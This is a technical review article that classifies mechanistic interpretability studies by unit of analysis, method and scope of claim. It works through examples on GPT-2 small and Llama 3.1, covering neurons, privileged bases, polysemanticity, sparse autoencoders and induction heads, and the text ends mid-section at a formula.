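# Classifying mechanistic interpretability methods by unit of analysis, method and scope of claim

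## What is being classified, and along which three lines

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by examining what happens inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. These are not set by hand but by a training procedure, which adjusts them until the network performs well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Training does not produce a description of how the network works, so researchers in the field try to supply parts of one.

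Mechanistic interpretability studies are hard to compare. One group reports what a single neuron responds to, another replaces the output of a whole layer and records what stops working, and a third describes two dozen components that work together on one kind of sentence. All three may claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers. To compare two results, a reader needs to know which part of the network the researchers examined, what they did to it, and how broadly they claim the conclusion applies.

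### From a prompt to a prediction

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" splits into fourteen tokens, and the right continuation is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so the task is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this task to study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 components.

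The computation that leads from the prompt to the prediction is the forward pass. It starts with a lookup: for each token the model fetches a vector (in GPT-2 small, a list of 768 numbers) and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. These sums are the first values of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each consists of an attention block with 12 attention heads, followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, one layer computes

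$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \text{head}_h(x_{\le i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}}),$$

leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$ a head compares a "query" vector, computed from the residual stream there, with a "key" vector for that position and each earlier one. It turns the resulting scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, positive numbers that add up to one. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token's position a large weight. Its output is then

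$$\text{head}(x_{\le i}) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

where the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. In the example, the model makes its prediction at the final "to", and "Mary" stands twelve positions earlier. Only attention carries information from one position to another, so some head must bring the name forward, or at least something that depends on it.

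The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron, and every neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. (More generally, an activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing an input.)

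After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. To measure performance on the prompt, researchers often take the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". By the definition of softmax,

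$$z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}}.$$

Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this kind, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations other than the two names. The logit difference leaves those out and compares only Mary and John.

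*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because of this adding, the logits are a sum with one term for the token's initial vector, one for each head and one for each MLP, if one treats the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling. The logit difference therefore splits into direct contributions from individual components, which matters for nearly every method in the field. A head can also act indirectly by changing what later heads and MLPs receive, but the sum does not show this effect separately.

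### Three questions to ask of a study

The unit of analysis is the object that the researchers treat as one thing. It may be a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a feature or a circuit. A feature is a property of the input together with the direction or subspace of activations that researchers take to represent it. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers believe carries out a behaviour.

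The second line of classification is method, which can be observational, causal or decompositional. An observational method records activations or weights without changing the computation. A causal method changes something inside the network and measures the effect. A decompositional method splits activations or weights into new candidate units.

The third line is the scope of the claim, which is how widely the conclusion applies. A single-example claim concerns what the network did on one input. A class claim covers a specified set or distribution of inputs, such as all prompts built on one template. A universal claim covers every input to a model, or every model of some kind.

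The answers can vary independently. Three claims about one attention head in GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) illustrate this.

| Claim | What the researcher does | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| On the Mary and John prompt, the head attends mostly to "Mary". | Observes | Single example |
| On prompts of this type, swapping in the head's output from a prompt with other names lowers the logit difference. | Intervenes | Class |
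| The head copies any name it attends to, whatever the input. | Observes (reads the weights) | Universal |

The method does not determine the scope here. A researcher could make the swap on the Mary and John prompt alone, or average the attention over thousands of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the attention for this head and two others that behave similarly, and found a mean attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. That average does not establish that the head affects the answer, so they also replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a prompt with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell sharply.

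In a separate calculation to test copying, they took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP, applied the head's $W_{OV}$ and the final matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence about names in one family of prompts, but the universal claim in the table goes well beyond it.

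### Earlier classifications

Several classifications already exist, and one of the earlier ones includes scope. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) call an explanation local if it concerns the prediction on a single input, semi-local if it covers something like a group of similar inputs, and global if it concerns the whole network. They see a gradual transition between these. The three scopes above follow theirs closely, except that a universal claim may also cover many models.

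Their other two dimensions suit mechanistic work less well. The first separates passive methods, which explain a network after training, from active ones, which change its architecture or training to make it easier to explain. By that definition, deleting a head from a trained model is as passive as only observing it. The second sorts explanations by form: similar examples, credit assigned to parts of the input, the meaning of hidden neurons or layers, and logical rules. All work on the network's internals falls into the single category for hidden neurons or layers.

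In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) classified over 300 works mainly by the part of the network they concern: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations. Within each category, they distinguished methods applied during training from those applied afterwards. They acknowledge that dividing methods by part of the network sometimes separates related ones. For instance, techniques that make individual weights specialise in a task closely resemble techniques that do the same for neurons. Their scheme does not classify methods by scope or separate observation from intervention. The entries under neurons include both searching a dataset for inputs that excite a neuron and deleting the neuron, although they note that deletion can help establish a causal relationship.

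In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) also classify first by unit. Their unit is the mediator, a part of the network through which the input influences the output. Mediators range from whole layers, heads and neurons to directions in activation space that line up with no single neuron. The survey sorts search methods by kind of mediator because a researcher can test a model's finite set of heads one by one, but needs some optimisation procedure to find candidates among infinitely many directions. The three lines are therefore independent as questions, but the choice of unit narrows the choice of method. Scope enters this scheme only as a standard of quality. In the journal version, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list generality among the criteria for a good mediator and note that researchers measure it less often than faithfulness or sparsity.

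Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, come closest to a full scheme. They ask whether a method observes or intervenes, whether it applies during or after training, how local it is, and how comprehensive it is. However, they use "local" differently from Zhang and colleagues. Bereska and Gavves define locality as the scope of the analysis, from individual neurons to entire architectures, which is mostly a matter of how large the unit is. Zhang and colleagues call an explanation local if it covers one input. Suppose a researcher uses activation patching to replace one head's activation with its activation from another input, and averages the effect over a thousand similar prompts. Bereska and Gavves would call the study local because it examines one head, and Zhang and colleagues would call it semi-local because it covers a group of similar inputs,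 so the two labels don't conflict.

Other schemes group methods by the researcher's purpose or workflow. Ferrando and colleagues divide methods into those that localise the parts responsible for a prediction and those that decode the information stored in activations. *Mechanist* (2026) presents an AI system that designs and runs interpretability experiments, choosing from a library of 32 methods in eleven families. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. If validation fails, the researcher revises the decomposition or the description. This is a good account of how a project runs, but it is less useful for telling two papers apart, since one paper may contain all three steps.

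Sharkey and colleagues also settle much of the question of scope by defining the field as the study of how a model solves a general class of problems. They leave the question of why a model made one particular decision to an older line of research. That definition now looks too narrow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recognises two lines of work on circuits, one that explains a capability over a dataset of prompts and one that traces the model's decision on a single prompt.

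### Why decomposition is not a third way of testing

Observational and causal methods study a unit, while decompositional methods are ways of obtaining units to study. The most common decompositional tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small additional network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. When training ends, the researcher has thousands of latents but doesn't yet know what any of them does. The researcher can learn what a latent responds to by observation, recording the texts that activate it. Learning whether the model uses the latent requires intervention, in which the researcher removes or amplifies it and measures the output.

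In their surveys, Bereska and Gavves classify sparse autoencoders under observation, while Mueller and colleagues treat them as a way of searching for mediators. "Observation" is a fair description of the evidence they provide. Joshi and colleagues place sparse autoencoders on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions because the method produces a sparse description that reconstructs the training activations well, but doesn't show that it is the only such description.

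But the label hides how much an analysis depends on the choice of units. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that even unsupervised methods, which need no human labels, assume something about which components to study, and that the analysis fails if the assumption about the basic units is wrong. A researcher can run a flawless intervention on a badly chosen latent and learn something true about an object that plays no distinct role in the model. Keeping to neurons, heads and layers does not avoid the problem, because it means accepting the decomposition that the architecture provides. Sharkey and colleagues consider that decomposition poor because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and layers are too coarse. A full entry for a sparse autoencoder study should therefore record, under method, both the decomposition and what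 the researchers then did with the latents.

### What "mechanistic" requires

Researchers have long disputed whether observation alone can count as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in work on image networks. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the term since then. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms at the level of a network's intermediate representations, and the broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. There are also two cultural senses. One covers work by the community that grew up around Olah's programme and concerns about AI safety, and the other covers all of AI interpretability.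 The cultural senses may explain why a paper carries the label, but they don't help a reader judge its evidence.

The narrow sense excludes correlating activations with inputs and describing the geometry of representations. Some researchers want a still narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would disqualify one of the field's best-known findings, the induction heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B", because the account does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

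Barez and colleagues take the causal side. They require an analysis to engage with the model's internals and to establish cause and effect through intervention. A probe, a classifier trained to read a property off the activations, fails the second requirement, but it can become mechanistic once researchers intervene on the direction it found. The case for this rule is strong, because a probe can read information that the model never uses. Joshi and colleagues add that anyone who speaks of "reverse engineering" a computation is already making a causal claim. However, Barez and colleagues' formal definition of the term requires only an examination of internal computations in relation to behaviour, without intervention.

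Mueller and colleagues prefer to call a study "mechanistic" if it works through a model's components or representations and, separately, "causal" if it intervenes on the inputs or the internals. Under these definitions, sparse autoencoders are mechanistic but correlational. LIME, which perturbs a model's input without using its internals, is causal but not mechanistic.

The disagreement is mostly about which word should be used to warn readers about the limits of the evidence. If a classification already records the method separately, the broad sense of "mechanistic" is better. It includes probes, attention patterns and sparse autoencoders, which often supply the candidates for later interventions. This is why Barez and colleagues cover such methods at length despite their criteria. The broad sense also gives readers no reason to treat the word "mechanistic" as proof that a mechanism has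 been identified. An intervention can show that a head matters on the tested prompts without showing what the head computes, and Barez and colleagues call this a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism.

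## Neurons

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and the activation of neuron 500 is the 500th number in the nonlinear function's output vector. Newer models such as Llama 3.1 use a gated MLP, which computes two numbers for each neuron, passes one through the nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. The product is the neuron's activation.

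Some researchers use "neuron" more broadly. Mueller and colleagues apply it to the coordinates of any activation vector, including the vector an MLP adds to the residual stream, though they acknowledge that this hides differences in what neurons in different places encode. The broader usage also hides a mathematical difference, because the network processes coordinates separately in only some of these vectors.

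### Privileged bases

A vector's coordinates depend on the chosen set of axes, called a basis. A basis is privileged when the architecture encourages features to line up with it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from Elhage and colleagues (2021). The encouragement comes from an operation whose result depends on the choice of axes, such as a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately.

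Two neurons are enough to see this. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Take the activation vector $a = (5, -5)$ and a rotation of the plane by about 53 degrees:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\,\text{ReLU}(a) = R\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{ReLU}(Ra) = \text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}7\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}7\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

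Rotating after the ReLU gives a different result from rotating before it, because the ReLU sets the second neuron to zero in the original axes but leaves both neurons active in the rotated ones. Rotating the neurons of a trained MLP therefore changes the function the network computes. The only changes that preserve this function are reordering the neurons and, with ReLU, multiplying a neuron by a positive constant while dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant.

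The residual stream is different because the layers read from it through matrices. Suppose a later component reads the vector $x = (5, -5)$ with the weights $w = (2, 1)$, which gives the product $10 - 5 = 5$. A rotation that turns $x$ into $(7, 1)$ turns $w$ into $(0.4, 2.2)$, and their product is still $2.8 + 2.2 = 5$. Similarly, rotating a model's whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it gives a model with identical outputs in which coordinate 500 means something else. The normalisation step in Llama 3.1 does not prevent this, since it divides by the vector's root mean square, which a rotation preserves, and any fixed scaling of single coordinates can be merged into the next matrix. In practice the symmetry is slightly less perfect, because the usual training algorithms scale the updates of each weight separately and can leave some coordinates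 looking unusual.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a network's outputs alone can't single out one set of coordinates for its internal vectors. For any invertible matrix $A$, the network could replace an internal vector $h$ with $Ah$ and undo $A$ at the start of the next step, leaving its outputs unchanged. This applies to MLP neurons too, but there the rewritten network needs an extra matrix directly after the nonlinear function, and the original neurons are still present just before it. The privileged basis is therefore a property of how the network computes its outputs.

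The difference seems to matter in practice. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of coordinates that would preserve subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and they needed about 100 times fewer from the MLP's hidden vector than from its output vector. The output is the hidden vector multiplied by a matrix, so it contains no additional information. They hypothesize that the hidden vector's privileged basis explains the gap.

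### What speaks for the neuron

MLP neurons are part of the model, so researchers can read their activations directly. Sparse autoencoder latents, by contrast, require extra training and reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly. Neurons can also be read at every stage of the model's training without further work, which helps researchers follow how a behaviour develops.

GPT-2 small has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so a researcher can also remove every one in turn on a prompt. This search requires no prior idea of how the model performs the task, which Mueller and colleagues count as another advantage. Testing every group of neurons this way quickly becomes impractical, since GPT-2 small has about 680 million pairs alone.

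People can also interpret some individual neurons. Barez and colleagues report that Karpathy and colleagues (2015) and Li and colleagues (2016) inspected by hand recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Both studies were purely observational.

Bau and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, supplied the missing intervention for image networks. One of the networks they studied was a generative adversarial network, which produces pictures. A "unit" in such a network is a channel, meaning the output of one filter across the whole picture, so it is slightly larger than a single coordinate. According to Mueller and colleagues, Bau and colleagues located units responsible for kinds of object, such as trees or windows, then switched them off or forced them on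 to test their causal role. These interventions changed what the network produced, so at least some units that look meaningful have the causal role their labels suggest.

### Polysemantic neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. No short label would describe this neuron correctly. The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Grouping neurons does not solve the problem, because the group still includes each neuron's unrelated responses.

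Whether the examples that activate a unit are unrelated is partly the reader's judgement. Hu, Cao and colleagues turn this judgement into a score for their own candidate units. They take up to ten inputs that activate a unit, find the largest subset that one concept can explain, and divide its size by the number of inputs. A unit that responds only to days of the week scores 1, and one whose ten examples divide equally between days of the week and kitchen tools scores 0.5. The score depends on the sample, and ten examples may all miss a rare second meaning.

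Polysemanticity complicates interventions as well as labels. Removing the neuron in Mueller and colleagues' example would remove signals about both animal names and numbers, so a change in the output would not show which signal the model had been using.

### Selectivity against importance

One might hope to avoid the trouble by studying only the neurons with clean responses. Selectivity measures how clean a response is. A common index compares a unit's mean activation on its favourite class of inputs, $\mu_{\max}$, with its mean activation on all the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

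$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

A unit that averages 4 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6, and one that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1. Importance is different from selectivity, and researchers measure it by removing the unit and recording how far performance falls.

Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance to the network's performance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite this result alongside that of Bau and colleagues and conclude that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. They also cite a parallel from neuroscience, where researchers can still decode task variables from the combined activity of many cells in the prefrontal cortex after excluding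 the individually selective ones.

The two findings are compatible. Bau and colleagues showed that some interpretable units matter, and Morcos and colleagues showed that one cannot pick out the units that matter by how selective they are. The arithmetic of a transformer makes this unsurprising. A neuron with activation $a$ adds the vector $a v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is fixed. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the vectors that the final matrix uses to score tokens A and B, and one again treats the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling, the neuron's direct contribution to the logit difference is

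$$a \; v \cdot (u_A - u_B).$$

A neuron's selectivity depends only on how $a$ varies between inputs, while its importance also depends on the direction of $v$ and on how later components use the neuron's output. A perfectly selective neuron contributes nothing to the choice between A and B if its $v$ is orthogonal to $u_A - u_B$ and no later component uses its output.

### Neurons and learned features in 2025 and 2026

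By 2025 most work on fine-grained circuits had moved from neurons to the latents of sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries, because researchers believed neurons were too tangled to give small circuits. Arora and colleagues tested that belief. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, where the model should, for example, continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Some of their four sentence templates placed another noun between the subject and the verb. For each template they scored every neuron on 300 pairs of prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones. On 40 further pairs they then replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons with averages and measured how much of the logit difference remained.

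In Llama 3.1 8B, which has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the task performance. Ablating them destroyed nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents had to be at least as large to reach the same performance. Arora and colleagues attribute the weaker results for neurons in earlier comparisons partly to the use of MLP outputs, which lack a privileged basis, and partly to the scoring method. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's effect from gradients at several points between two activations. Neurons still performed somewhat worse than latents with this method. The gap closed with RelP, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations at the current input and needs only one gradient calculation.

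This is a class claim about four templates. The attention heads kept running throughout, so the 200 neurons do not perform agreement alone. A small circuit can also include polysemantic neurons, which may be necessary for agreement and still respond to many other things in other contexts.

A second experiment addresses the meaning of neurons more directly. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the instruction-tuned version of the model must get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores, selected 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling a single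 neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 such questions. This is impressive for one neuron, but the 23 neurons were a hand-picked minority, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The other recent comparison comes out against neurons. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, ask what would make something a basic unit of representation, and *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* develops the same framework. Both papers treat an activation vector $m$ as a weighted sum of candidate directions. For neurons, $m$ is the output of the MLP, the weights are the neurons' activations, and the directions are the vectors $v$ that the neurons write. The first criterion, which the later paper calls fidelity, is the share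 of variance that the sum $\hat m$ reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert m_i - \hat m_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert m_i - \bar m \rVert^2}.$$

Neurons score exactly 1, because the MLP computes its output as this very sum.

Stability, the second criterion, concerns whether different combinations of units can produce the same vector. Let $K$ be the largest number of units with a non-zero weight on any input, and let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between two directions (their inner product, after an adjustment for the shape of the data). Each vector has only one decomposition into $K$ or fewer units if

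$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}.$$

To see why, suppose two different combinations gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most $2K$ directions that equals zero. The other $2K-1$ directions would then have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient, but their overlaps with it are too small. Real directions rarely all satisfy the condition, so the stability score is the largest quantile $q$ at which the condition holds for the $q$-quantiles of overlap and of the number of active units.

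In the 2025 paper, neurons had a stability of 0.5% across about 20,000 named entities and all layers of three models. Latents from publicly released sparse autoencoders had a stability of 68.2%, but reproduced only 48.8% of the variance. The 2026 paper finds the same pattern. Its results also suggest how much the 48.8% figure depends on the data, since one set of released dictionaries for the model Gemma 2 2B reached a fidelity of 72% on Wikipedia text. Dictionaries that Hu, Cao and colleagues trained themselves, whose latents switch on only beyond a positive or negative threshold, exceeded 95% on fidelity and 98% on stability in every language model they tested.

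The score of 0.5% follows almost automatically from the definition. The nonlinear function in Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever returns exactly zero, so if every non-zero activation counts, nearly all of a layer's 14,336 neurons are active on every input. The overlap between directions would then have to stay below 1/28,671, or about 0.000035. Arora and colleagues instead counted how many neurons must keep their true values for one behaviour to survive. The two results do not contradict each other, because a layer can have thousands of slightly active neurons of which a few dozen matter for a given task.

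Hu, Cao and colleagues also link low stability to polysemanticity. They report a rank correlation of 0.71 between stability and their monosemanticity score across 40 combinations of dataset, model and dictionary. All 40 use sparse autoencoders, so the correlation does not test neurons. Researchers can also read a neuron's activation directly, without recovering it from the sum. The ambiguity affects later layers, which receive only the sum.

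How well neurons serve as units may also depend on training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, but the constraint made the model less capable. For ordinary models, the evidence supports using neurons to locate what matters for a task, and any new dictionary should have to outperform them at this. There is much less evidence that each neuron has its own meaning.

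### A neuron with two topics

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on texts about chess or cooking and 0 on everything else. When a researcher removes it, the logit difference between "knight" and "bishop" falls by 2 on a chess prompt, but the difference between "salt" and "sugar" stays the same on a cooking prompt. Whether to call this a chess neuron depends on whether the label describes the texts that activate it or the measured effects of removing it.

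The neuron writes the same vector, $4v$, in both cases. If $v \cdot (u_{\text{knight}} - u_{\text{bishop}}) = 0.5$ and $v \cdot (u_{\text{salt}} - u_{\text{sugar}}) = 0$, the direct contributions are 2 and 0, which matches what the researcher saw. The effect could also be indirect, if a later neuron responds to $v$ only when other chess information has already brought that neuron close to its threshold.

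The neuron is one unit by the definition, since a neuron is a position in a vector, whatever it responds to. It is also polysemantic, a term that describes responses, because it responds to both chess and cooking. With equal numbers of examples from the two topics, it would score 0.5 for single meaning. Its selectivity between them is zero, although removing it affects chess prompts and apparently not cooking prompts. Averaging over a test set could nearly hide this effect. If one prompt in twenty were about chess and removal had no effect on the rest, the mean drop would be only 0.1.

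The null result for cooking may not mean that the neuron has no effect there. The neuron may raise "salt" and "sugar" equally against all other words, which would leave the difference between the two unchanged, so the researcher should also compare the full distribution of next-token probabilities. Later components may also have compensated for the loss, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues note they do when attention heads are removed.

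If the full distribution does not change either, the label "chess neuron" is useful for choosing which neuron to remove to disturb the model's choice between chess pieces, since removing this one will do so without visible harm to the cooking prompts. The label is misleading for anyone who wants to detect texts about chess from the neuron's activation, because every recipe will give a false positive.

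## Attention heads and layers

An attention head is a larger and more complicated unit than a neuron. A neuron always writes the same vector, scaled up or down, while a head in GPT-2 small can write in up to 64 independent directions, and what it writes depends on all the tokens so far. Layers are larger still, and the word "layer" has two meanings that support different conclusions.

### The two halves of a head

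Recall that a head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the attention weights are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the weights that produce queries and keys. $W_{OV}$ combines a matrix that compresses the residual stream to 64 numbers, called values, with one that expands the result back to 768.

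In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) divide an attention head into two parts. The query-key (QK) part determines which positions the head reads from, and the output-value (OV) part determines what it writes when it reads from them. They call these parts "circuits", though each is only a path through one head. With the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input. In a transformer without MLPs, a researcher can record every attention weight in one run, hold the weights at those values in a second run, and obtain logits that are a linear function of the tokens.

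The split also explains some of a head's errors. Suppose one head in a one-layer model helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK part makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV part uses "keep" to raise the logits for "mind" and "bay". Since the OV part has no access to the current word, the head must also raise the logits for "bay" after "keep in" and "mind" after "keep at". Elhage and colleagues often found such side effects in the weights of small models.

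The 64 values inside a head have no privileged basis. Rotating them and undoing the rotation in the expanding matrix leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged, so no single value has a meaning of its own. Mixing the values of two heads would change what the model computes, because each head has its own softmax. The head is therefore the smallest unit that the architecture distinguishes.

### Why heads can be separated

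The usual description of a transformer makes the heads of a layer look inseparable. It places their results $r^1, \dots, r^{12}$ side by side in one vector and multiplies this by a single large matrix. But cutting the matrix into twelve blocks gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} r^1 & \cdots & r^{12} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^{12} \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} r^h W_O^h,$$

so each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. No head receives the output of another head in the same layer. A researcher can remove one term of the sum without changing the other eleven.

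The effect of removing two heads together on the model's answer may not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that when two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both does serious damage. It reports that Michel and colleagues (2019) removed the 144 heads of BERT, an older language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance. Some of those heads may have had a substitute, so a small effect does not show that a head's function is unimportant.

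### An induction head step by step

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. Given "A B C D A", it raises the logit of B, because B followed A earlier. Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, where it takes one head in each layer.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The residual stream at B's position then contains B's own vector, $e_B$, and a second vector, $e_A W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$, which encodes that the previous token was A.

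In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the final A and compares it with the key at every position. Its score for the position of B includes the term

$$e_A \, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} \, \big(e_A W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\big)^{\top},$$

which is large because the two tokens in it are the same. The table shows the whole sequence with invented scores. The start token is a special token at the beginning of the text, and induction heads attend to it when they find no match.

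| Token | What the previous-token head adds | Score from the final A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | nothing useful | 2 | 0.02 |
| A | "previous token was start" | 0 | under 0.01 |
| B | "previous token was A" | 6 | 0.97 |
| C | "previous token was B" | 0 | under 0.01 |
| D | "previous token was C" | 0 | under 0.01 |
| A | "previous token was D" | 0 | under 0.01 |

Finally, the induction head's OV part reads B's own vector at the position it attends to and raises B's logit. Without the previous-token head, B's score would drop from 6 to 0. The induction head would then put about 60% of its attention on the start token and spread the rest evenly, so it would no longer favour B.

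Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowing which words usually follow each other does not help. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. The weights were also consistent with the account. The matrix in the score above tended to match tokens with themselves, and the heads' OV parts tended to raise the logit of the token they attended to. For these small models, the account explains how the model recognises the repetition, a step that Saphra and Wiegreffe found missing from the general story about induction heads.

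An induction head's role depends on an earlier head as well as on its own weights, so the term "induction head" describes a pair of heads. In the sequence A B C, if the first-layer head attended two positions back instead of one, the information about A would sit at C, and the same induction head would predict C instead of B after a later A.

Elhage and colleagues call this dependence K-composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's keys. An earlier head can also change the queries (Q-composition) or the values (V-composition). In V-composition, the two heads act like one, so if both copy from the previous position, together they copy from two positions back. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could in principle combine in this way. In the two-layer model, removing all such paths had only a small effect, though Elhage and colleagues suspected the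 paths might matter more in larger models.

K-composition also occurs in large models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that tends to link a place with something that does not belong to it. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

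In a text about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The tokens alone would not have shown why the head attended to "a".

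### Heads with unrelated functions

Heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out how common this is by inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the heads' results, placed side by side. Each latent's direction $d_i$ then consists of twelve slices, one per head, and the share of latent $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

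$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

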